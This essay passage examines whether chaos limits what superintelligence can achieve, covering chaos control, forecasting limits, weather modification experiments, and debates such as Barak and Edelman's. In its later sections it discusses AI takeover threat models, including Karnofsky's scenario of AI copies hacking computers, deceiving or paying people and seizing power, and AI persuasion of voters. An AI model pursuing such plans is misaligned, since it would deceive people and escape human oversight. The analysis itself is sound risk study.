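where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. A 10-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre either way needs about 22 shakes a second. Touchette and Lloyd call this sort of thing open-loop control, because the motor does the same thing whatever the pendulum is doing. The shaking makes the upright position stable, so there are no growing errors left to correct. Finding such a trick takes thought, but running it takes none.

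### Steering chaos with small pushes

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems with very small adjustments. A chaotic system never settles down, but its motion passes close to many regular cycles, any of which it could repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so the system follows one briefly and then veers away. The method is to choose a cycle, wait until the system comes near it on its own, and then adjust the system slightly at every step to keep it there. Small adjustments are enough because each one only has to cancel a small deviation.

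Touchette and Lloyd demonstrated the method on the logistic map, a rule often used as a simple model of a changing population:

next *x* = *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the population as a share of its maximum, and *r* is its growth rate. At *r* = 3.7825 the population varies chaotically from year to year. It would stay at 0.7356 if it landed there exactly, but near that value each year multiplies any deviation by about −1.78. If the population is 0.004 too high this year, it will be 0.007 too low next year, 0.013 too high the year after, and then 0.023 too low.

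The controller measures *x* each year. Whenever *x* lies between 0.725 and 0.745, it raises *r* by seven times the deviation if the population is too high, and lowers *r* by seven times the deviation if it is too low. A population that is too high is about to fall too far, and a higher growth rate *r* softens the fall. The deviation now goes from 0.004 too high to 0.0018 too low and then to 0.0007 too high. The controller never changes *r* by more than about two per cent.

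In the simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50 and off at step 150. It held the population close to its target in between, and the chaos returned as soon as it stopped. At this setting, the controller could not hold the population within a band narrower than about 1.5 times the smallest difference its sensor could register. At the most chaotic of the four settings they tried, the figure was 1.7.

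### How much information control needs

The connection between instability and measurement has a general form, the data-rate theorem. It applies to linear systems, in which an error in each direction grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups with proving versions of it under different assumptions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the factors greater than one, then to hold the system steady, information must reach the controller at a rate of more than

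log₂ λ₁ + log₂ λ₂ + …

bits per step. Directions in which errors shrink cost nothing. A system whose errors double in one direction and quadruple in another needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

Suppose a pinball player knows that the ball's path lies somewhere within a narrow strip. After one bounce the strip is five times as wide. To know as much as she did before, she needs a measurement that shows which fifth of the wider strip the ball is in. A message of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so she needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. She cannot receive a fraction of a bit, but she can average 2.3 bits over several bounces. Seven bits every three bounces distinguish 128 possibilities, enough for the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 that three bounces create.

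The same arithmetic gives the twelve-bounce limit. Measuring the ball's position to within an atom's width, across a range of two centimetres, means picking out one possibility among 200 million, which takes about 27.6 bits. Each bounce uses up 2.32 bits, so they run out after about 11.9 bounces. The prediction horizon is inversely proportional to the Lyapunov exponent *L*, and holding a system against a single growing error takes *L*/ln 2 bits per unit of time. A larger *L* therefore shortens the forecast and raises the rate at which a controller needs information. A controller can replenish its bits by continuing to measure, whereas a forecaster who measures once has a fixed supply.

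If a pinball bounces twenty times a second, the player needs about 46 bits of information a second to control it, and an ordinary video camera delivers millions. Controlling the weather completely would take far more information, because errors grow in a vast number of directions at once.

Few people need complete control, however. *Invariance Entropy of Hyperbolic Control Sets* (2014) uses Lyapunov exponents to calculate the information needed to keep certain nonlinear systems within a chosen region. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, showed that some of the instability may require no information to control. The information needed is at least the total instability minus the part that never carries the system out of the region. If the system would stay in the region anyway, no information is needed, however chaotic its motion inside. For example, July weather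 in Paris stays within its normal range without anyone controlling it.

By the same reasoning, controlling pinball can take less information. A player who wants the ball to keep hitting disks, and does not care which, has two acceptable targets after every bounce. If errors grow exactly fivefold, that freedom lowers Kawan's minimum by one bit, to about 1.3 bits per bounce. Kawan proved that the minimum can be reached in two extreme cases and left the general case open, so the player may need more.

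All these figures assume that the measurements arrive intact. Over a typical noisy link, according to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, no controller can make the probability of a large error fall faster than a power of its size. An error ten times larger than usual may therefore be uncommon but still likely enough to be a concern in a system where a single large error is a disaster.

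### How much long forecasts are worth

Economists have studied the same trade-off between foresight and correction. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a person who must keep adapting to a changing world. Each period, she receives forecasts of varying accuracy for all future periods. A forecast made two years ahead is replaced a year later by a new one for the same date. She can change her plans each time, but one big change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If the cost is the square of the change, one shift of ten units costs 100, while ten shifts of one unit cost 10.

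This assumption favours long forecasts, which let her start moving early. Even so, Millner and Heyen found that short forecasts can be much more valuable than long ones. This can hold when adjustment is expensive, the distant future is very uncertain and she cares a great deal about it.

Long forecasts can still be useful when a decision cannot be revised. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later.

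Some planners ask for long-range forecasts even when the forecasts are useless as predictions. The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, and some of his colleagues had to predict the weather a month ahead. When statisticians found that these predictions were no better than chance, the forecasters asked to stop making them. By Arrow's account, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

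### Controlling the weather

The best-known slogan for the idea that control can replace prediction is usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the words to *Infinite in All Directions*, where the physicist Freeman Dyson summarized, in his own wording, a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) notes that von Neumann himself listed weather modification as a possible result of his research when he applied for funding for early computer forecasts. As Dyson remembered it, von Neumann wanted aircraft with smoke generators to warm or cool the air at well-chosen places, and he expected weather control to be routine in the 1960s.

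Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because von Neumann did not know about chaos. Dyson wrote that a small push usually moves a chaotic system from one unpredictable motion into another. This is true of a single push, but the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke succeeds because it keeps applying pushes.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the solution of Lorenz's three equations of 1963 in one region by continuing to push it. The solution loops around one of two regions, which look like a butterfly's wings when plotted, and crosses between them at irregular intervals. One computer run stood in for the real weather, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it, about nine per loop. From these it made three slightly different forecasts, each four loops long. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller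 used the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed to choose a small push.

Pushes about 3 per cent as large as the typical measurement error kept the system in its wing for more than 100 loops in 39 out of 40 trials. Pushes less than half that size worked in only two trials, and pushes ten times that size worked in 21. The successful pushes seem to have moved the system into parts of the wing where it changed about half as fast as it did without control.

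The controller still had to look ahead, and it almost always failed when the forecasts were shorter than about two and a half loops. The system takes about 2.3 loops on average to change wings, so a shorter forecast often shows the danger too late. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a better method that uses all the forecasts instead of the difference between two. It controlled the same equations with shorter forecasts and smaller pushes, so in this case better reasoning replaced some of the need for long forecasts and strong pushes.

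Larger models are harder to control. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) tried to prevent extreme values in a simplified atmosphere made of many linked points (*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*). Control was less successful with shorter forecasts or fewer measurements. In one setting, the success rate fell to about 60 per cent when the controller could push at only one point.

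*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, October 2025) reported the first test in a realistic simulation, an attempt to weaken a tropical cyclone by drying the air just above the sea. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller measured the simulated storm, ran a hundred forecasts one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour. The best places were about 250 kilometres from the centre. The storm weakened in every version of the experiment except the one that confined the drying to the smallest area. The controller might need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometres at any one time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the sea surface.

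Sawada and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. Their controller measured wind, temperature and humidity every ten kilometres with very small errors, and it forecast the storm with the same model that had simulated it. No one has such measurements over a real ocean, or a perfect model of a real storm. The method also required removing about half a gram of water per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or nearly 300,000 tonnes over 1,000 square kilometres.

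Experiments on real storms have been disappointing. In September 1961 an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther. A second aircraft measured weaker winds afterward, but Project Stormfury, which continued the attempts from 1962 to 1981, never established that seeding weakens hurricanes. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Chaos theory has not ruled out von Neumann's idea, but after more than seventy years it has worked only in computer simulations.

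### Does the chaos argument prove too much?

Another common reply to Heninger and Johnson is that their argument would also rule out things people have already done, such as travelling to the moon and surviving winters in Antarctica. If planning needs prediction and much of the world is chaotic, people should not be able to plan far ahead either. They managed these things by finding and using the predictable parts of the world, much as a pinball player uses the ramps.

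Chaos would leave a superintelligence little room to improve on humans only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Anyone who argues that they have must also explain why ordinary human progress is about to stop. This objection counts against anyone who concludes from pinball or the weather that greater intelligence would achieve little in general, but not against Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some tasks have low limits on performance.

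A capable agent can also choose which problems to face. Branwen points out that if one option leads to chaos and another reliably gives a good result, an agent has no reason to learn anything about the chaos. Someone who wanted a high pinball score could steer the ball with magnets, hire an expert, or open the back of the machine. People who cannot stop a hurricane can change insurance rules so that fewer houses stand in its path.

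One of Branwen's arguments is weaker. He holds that a system that is extremely sensitive at some moments must be extremely insensitive at others, so a controller can avoid the sensitive ones. Miyoshi and Sun's controller found calmer regions in Lorenz's equations, but a system need not have such regions. On Heninger's board, each bounce multiplies errors by at least five, and a player can escape that only by keeping the ball away from the disks, as experts do.

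### What control still requires

Feedback fails if it arrives too late. On Heninger's board, the ball crosses from one disk to the next in about a twentieth of a second. If a machine responds in 20 milliseconds, the ball travels less than half a bounce and an error roughly doubles before the correction. If a person needs a fifth of a second, the ball travels four bounces, and an error of 0.1 millimetre grows to more than six centimetres before she moves. She could still miss, however intelligent she was. Feedback also fails without enough force, as the 300,000 tonnes of water show.

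Control also requires continuous, or at least frequent, contact with the system. When Touchette and Lloyd switched off their controller, the population immediately became chaotic again. If human behaviour is chaotic in a similar way, which nobody knows, a superintelligence trying to manipulate someone would have to correct their behaviour repeatedly, and a few weeks without contact might undo much of its work. It would not have this problem if it could leave the person with a lasting belief or habit, because the person would then correct their own behaviour.

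Other agents also use feedback. If someone opens a window to cool a heated room, the thermostat turns the heating up. It responds to the temperature it measures, without any information about who opened the window or why. Similarly, people who keep watching and adjusting can undo a clever plan without understanding it, as long as the plan does not disable them first. They can also make themselves hard to predict by making some decisions at random.

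In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, intelligence supplies only the decision, while estimation needs sensors and actuation needs a means of acting on the system. The control reply therefore succeeds against Heninger's conclusion but does not defend thinkism. Chaos does not stop an agent from achieving things if the agent can keep measuring and acting. An intelligence that can measure and act only once is still subject to the twelve-bounce limit.

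## Does extra intelligence still pay off in long-range strategy?

A pinball player learns within a second whether a shot worked, but the head of a company may wait ten years to see how a strategy turned out. By then so much else has happened that people can still disagree about whether it succeeded. Feedback works badly when it is this slow, so strategists must rely more on foresight, which chaos limits.

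In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use this point to argue against the common fear that an AI with its own goals could outmanoeuvre humanity. They expect AI to surpass people in programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that can plan years ahead. But they doubt that its long-term plans would give it much of an advantage.

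One way to separate short-range from long-range work is by how soon someone can judge it. Designing a bridge is short-range work because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge must stand for decades. Choosing shares for the best return next week is also short-range. Planning how to make a company as valuable as possible over ten years is long-range, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

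Better information processing helps a great deal with short-range work, but uncertainty builds up as the horizon lengthens, until the most sophisticated forecasts are no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman see this pattern in weather and economic forecasts and expect it wherever large numbers of unpredictable people interact. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

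Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can give reasons that people can check, for instance that selling a product at a loss will win market share. An AI chief executive would do better than a human with such advisers only by finding strategies that no short explanation can justify, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works because of a vast tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for such plans to work, and that few boards would follow one blindly. An AI trying to seize power would have the same problem, because it would face people equipped with powerful short-range AI.

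Training is another obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching the reward is

(1 − *p*)^*H*

If a system has a one per cent chance of failing at each step, it will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Chess programs cope because a game has few legal moves and the program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Nobody can return a company to an earlier state to try a different strategy. The problem is smaller if trainers can find useful rewards along the way, since a system that can earn one every ten steps will reach the next one 90 per cent of the time.

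### What Swedish army tests show

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman turned to Sweden, where for decades the army tested nearly every young man. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The army gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9, based on a written test of abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary and spatial ability. The average score was 5.1.

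On tests of cognitive skill, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the population average, and lawyers and judges 0.9. The heads of large firms scored 0.85 above it, members of parliament 0.7, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that jobs that require long-range strategy demand less information processing than medicine or law, although several of them pay more. They argue that if raw cognitive skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

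They reproduced the cognitive scores and the pay, but not the accompanying leadership scores. A psychologist interviewed each man whose cognitive score was 5 or higher and scored his leadership based on his social maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability. These leadership scores averaged 5.3.

| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
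| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 staff | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 staff | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

The heads of large firms rank highest on leadership and the academic economists lowest. AI Impacts had suggested that a trade-off between intelligence and other traits could explain the Swedish figures. If a chief executive needs charisma as well as intelligence, firms will pass over some very clever candidates who lack it. This will lower the average intelligence of the people they choose, even if intelligence is just as useful to a chief executive as to a doctor.

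*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, but in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Personality was the best predictor of who became a chief executive.

Another pattern in the table counts against Barak and Edelman's reading. Chief executives' cognitive scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. In politics, scores rise from 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates to 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. If intelligence mattered less as decisions reached further and affected more people, scores should fall with firm size and political rank. Barak and Edelman reject the possibility that companies choose badly, because chief executives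 are so expensive. By the same reasoning, large companies probably have a good reason for choosing more intelligent chief executives than small companies do.

Adams and colleagues also report some results that favour Barak and Edelman, which indicate that an army test at 18 captures only a little of what makes a good chief executive. Pay rises steadily with test scores, but the scores account for only about a tenth of the premium that heads of large companies earn. When chief executives move between companies, their scores explain very little of the difference they make to each company's policies and performance. For every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers with a better combination of traits who never got such a job.

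Occupation is also a poor guide to how far ahead people think. One reader replied to the essay that many companies care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election, while scientists pursue programmes that take decades. He cited Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman made it work. Academic economists have the second-highest cognitive scores in the table, and research is not a short-range job.

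Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that power and money follow intelligence much less closely than chess results follow skill. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The best human chess players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to win about one game in 100,000. By contrast, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ. Grace suggests that most of what anyone can do today comes from knowledge and institutions built up by a whole society, so a genius gets only a somewhat larger share of the same technology as everyone else.

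This is good evidence about differences between people who live in one society and buy from the same shops, but weaker evidence about a machine far outside the human range of intelligence, or about thousands of machines that could build up knowledge of their own.

### Where extra skill gains the most

AI Impacts objects to one step in Barak and Edelman's reasoning. Barak and Edelman drew a curve in which the skill needed to make the best possible forecast rises with the horizon and then drops, because a rule of thumb is easy to apply. But finding good rules of thumb for unpredictable situations is hard, and so is knowing when to use them. The skill needed for the best forecast therefore need not drop, even though more intelligence adds less to the result at long horizons.

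As a made-up example, suppose an ordinary forecaster and a brilliant one answer the same yes-or-no questions. On questions about tomorrow, they get 97 and 99 per cent right, a lead of 2 points for the brilliant one. On questions about next year, they get 65 and 85 per cent right, a lead of 20 points. On questions about fifty years from now, they get 51 and 53 per cent right, so the lead is 2 points again, although the brilliant forecaster may have needed far more thought to reach 53 than to reach 99.

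AI Impacts adds that the horizon should account for how chaotic or complex a system is, as well as the number of years. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but hardly anyone can predict next week's share prices.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing forecasters, advises them to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work in the "Goldilocks zone" between them. Barak and Edelman cite this advice for their view, but how much it supports them depends on how wide the zone is.

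Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed Tetlock's results with this question in mind. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers estimated the probability that events such as Greece leaving the European Union or Robert Mugabe losing power in Zimbabwe would happen by a certain date. Tetlock measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no", so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

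After a year, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others (lower is better). A forecaster who always gave 65 per cent to the actual outcome would score 0.25, and one who always gave 57 per cent would score 0.37. Superforecasters also did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. Better judgment roughly tripled how far ahead people could forecast these political questions, whereas each tenfold improvement in starting data extends weather forecasts by only a few days.

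That gain has a limit. In an earlier study that took about fifteen years, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the task rather than the experts. They asked how different the twentieth century would have been if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls, and whether anyone could have predicted the difference.

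Sotala replies that fields can become more predictable as the people in them learn more, which happened in weather forecasting when theory replaced guesswork. Sotala also argues that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise itself. Superforecasters may not have been able to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could probably have predicted afterwards whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

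An economist whom Klein interviewed needed only three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10. It rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Less expert people whom Klein asked could name only two variables, and mostly forecast whatever suited their politics. Klein estimated that people can mentally simulate about three causes and six steps at a time, so Sotala thinks a machine that could handle dozens would have plenty of room to do better than people. This is plausible for a question like Poland's, but not for one that depends on a chance event, such as the sex of an unborn dictator.

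The future of a single person may be as hard to predict as the future of a country. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best entries cut the squared error by about a fifth for the two most predictable outcomes and about a twentieth for the other four. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that a sociologist had picked.

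Even with modern machine learning, 160 teams barely improved on predictions made from four well-chosen facts, as Barak and Edelman would expect for predictions several years ahead. This doesn't prove that nobody could do better, because the data may have left out whatever mattered most, such as a new friend or a good teacher.

AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters still led in October 2025 with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model. (This scale is half of Tetlock's, so always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.) The institute estimated that if the trend continued, AI would draw level around November 2026. That would mean AI could forecast as well as superforecasters within Tetlock's Goldilocks zone, but it would not show that the zone extends further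 into the future.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

People can sometimes predict who will win even when they can't predict the events along the way. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster. A spectator who plays badly would guess the same next move for either player, whichever looks best to her, but she would still expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

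Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport may not know which way he will turn at the next junction, but she is confident enough of arriving to have booked a flight. She needs to know only that he wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

People can reasonably expect a superintelligence to beat them without being able to say how. This does not refute Barak and Edelman, who doubt how far ahead the player can see, not whether a spectator can predict the winner. Kasparov can see the whole board and a friend driving a car can see the road, but a strategist planning ten years ahead can see much less.

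Still, Kasparov aims for positions that are usually good, such as a safe king and active pieces, and works out the details when he gets there instead of calculating to the end of the game. In the same way, a company or a government can collect money, allies and a good reputation, which will be useful in most futures. Barak and Edelman could answer that these are measurable goals, which a human leader with good short-range AI could pursue too. But whoever pursues them better then has the advantage, and Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't limit how large it can be.

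Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala also cites, say that skill still helps in some very uncertain fields, such as poker and warfare, where the best decisions reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. How much this helps depends on how many decisions a player makes. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even bet has about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 bets and about a 98 per cent chance after 10,000.

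This arithmetic is Barak and Edelman's strongest argument, since a chief executive makes only a few big decisions in a career, and a small edge in those would hardly show. But an organisation that ran thousands of ventures at once would be like the player with 10,000 bets.

Computer poker shows how a small edge can add up over many hands. In January 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four of the world's best professionals. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that it won by an average of about 0.15 of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Over a few dozen hands, the professionals could easily have been ahead. Libratus could not see its opponents' cards, but it had worked out a strategy that was hard to exploit whatever they held.

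The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at the same time, so they can break their promises. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it negotiated with the other players in English. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. However, these games last only an evening, and their rules do not change.

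Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, with a different handicap each time, such as a missing pawn. Komodo drew the first three and won the last. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Chess players value a knight at about 3 points and a full army at 39, so a knight is about 8 per cent of the total. By 2025 a version of the engine Leela, trained for such games, was beating grandmasters at fast chess despite starting without a knight.

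In chess, the amount of lost material that skill can make up for depends on the opponent and the time available, and it has grown as engines have improved. But an engine with only a king cannot win, because a king cannot checkmate on its own. Any advantage in intelligence can likewise fail if the other side starts with enough money, weapons or legal authority.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage, whereas they would have to show that no such strategy exists. He is right that a general tendency towards diminishing returns does not rule out exceptions. But unless the AI can try many strategies, it would also have to recognise the exception in advance. Suppose it has a hundred plans, each with an independent one per cent chance of working. If it can try them all, there is a 63 per cent chance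 that at least one will work. If the first failure exposes it, its chance of success is only one per cent. The objection is therefore weaker the fewer failures the AI can survive.

### People with AI tools against an AI that plans

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on both diminishing returns and the ability of people with short-range AI to keep up with an AI that can do everything. They offer two reasons to think these people can keep up.

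Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It took humanity thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. Even a complicated AI could therefore explain its reasoning to people or to simpler programs. Engineers may also be able to extract the useful parts of a long-range system and run them without its long-range goals. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, borrowed ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and then overtook it. This shows that people can copy good ideas out of a system, but it doesn't test whether they can remove long-range goals, because chess has none.

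In the 1990s and 2000s, chess teams of a human and a computer regularly beat computers playing alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human no longer had anything to add. People with tools can keep up with computers working alone only as long as they contribute something the tools lack.

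Grace thinks the gap between a person with AI tools and an independent AI could stay small for big, important tasks. She lists three advantages the independent AI might have. First, the tool version might not exist, if training keeps producing systems with goals of their own. Second, an AI that knows the final aim can consider it at every step, whereas a tool does only its own part. Third, using an ability that is part of one's mind is smoother than using a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic may get cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but she won't choose a better mortgage, because anyone would use a calculator for that. Smoothness matters most when speed is important, as in a fast-moving conflict. Human employers might also choose a slightly weaker system whose motives they trust.

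AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. It says Barak and Edelman's argument shows that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

Researchers have begun to test AI in something like the chief executive's role. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business with 500 dollars in the bank. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for months of simulated time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about 2,200 dollars in cash and stock, compared with 844 dollars for the one human who tried it. But every model had runs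 in which it went wrong, often because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. The individual steps were easy, but the models struggled to stay sensible over thousands of them.

Later models did much better. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year in a revised version of the game with about 8,000 dollars, though the designers estimated that a good strategy could make around 63,000. Vending machines are an easy case, because sales figures arrive every day and the owner can correct a bad price the next day. The game is weak evidence about decisions whose results take years to arrive, but it does show that an AI can run a simulated business for a long time by making many short-range decisions, without one grand plan. A chief executive spends much of the week doing the same, so Barak and Edelman's division between short-range and long-range work is less sharp than it looks.

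### Persuading people

Long-range plans usually need other people's help, and Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence does much to win it. They say that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog, or a toy from a child, knows how little being cleverer helps. But the example works because the owner has only a minute with one dog. With months of practice and some treats, people have taught dogs to herd sheep and guide the blind.

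In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran a far larger experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference this time. Special training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Packing the conversation with facts and figures was the most effective approach. The changes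 that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These effects are large for political messages but far short of mind control. Most people who talked to a model moved somewhat along a scale but kept their general outlook. The results fit AI Impacts' guess that there is a fairly low ceiling on manipulation, at least for a single conversation with a stranger. They don't show what an AI could do with someone who has talked to it every day for a year, or with the help of people who have something to gain. Grace also expects targets to adapt, with customers soon becoming much more sceptical as advertisements get much better.

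A modest effect per person can still add up to a large one. A canvasser may have twenty conversations in an evening, and an AI could have millions. Getting one voter in fifty to change sides is enough to decide many elections, provided the other side does not have its own AI.

### Numbers without brilliance

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI would not need to be a brilliant strategist to be dangerous. Training a system only about as capable as a skilled person would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

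Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ calculations a year, and 10³⁰ calculations could run about 300 million copies for a year. The result depends on both guesses. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the number would be about 3 million.

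These copies would not need sleep and could share what they learned. If they also shared a goal that conflicted with people's, Karnofsky wrote, they could earn money, hack into computers, get people's help by paying or deceiving them, and set up somewhere that was hard to attack. None of these steps requires predicting the world ten years ahead. Each is the kind of short-range work that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best, so their essay does little to rebut his argument.

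Grace's example of the Manhattan Project supports Karnofsky on this point, although she uses it to argue against fears of a single superhuman mind. Building the first atomic bombs took around 100,000 people several years. They still needed years after John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, joined them. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would probably have made a similar difference. A hundred thousand tireless copies of an ordinary physicist might have made a much bigger difference, though they would still have had to wait for the factories.

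Her other points do count against Karnofsky. When she wrote, nobody had measured the facts that determine how much of the world's thinking AI will do, or how much of that thinking will serve AI's own goals. If AI systems arrive gradually, most of them will be doing what their owners bought them to do, and their owners will keep the proceeds. The systems may have no property, vote or legal rights, and people may distrust them. Gradual arrival would also give people time to gain experience with small grabs for power before any large one was possible.

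Karnofsky's case therefore depends on whether the copies would act together against people and how much access people would give them. How the systems are trained and used affects both. A company that gives its AI agents bank accounts, passwords and permission to hire people has given them much of what Grace says they would lack.

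## How much can be learned from data already in hand?

Published papers can contain answers that their authors did not notice. Kelly's claim that nobody will learn how a cell ages by reading the literature assumes that the answer is not already there, and he may be right about ageing. But in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson, who had no medical training, connected two sets of papers that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 supported the idea.

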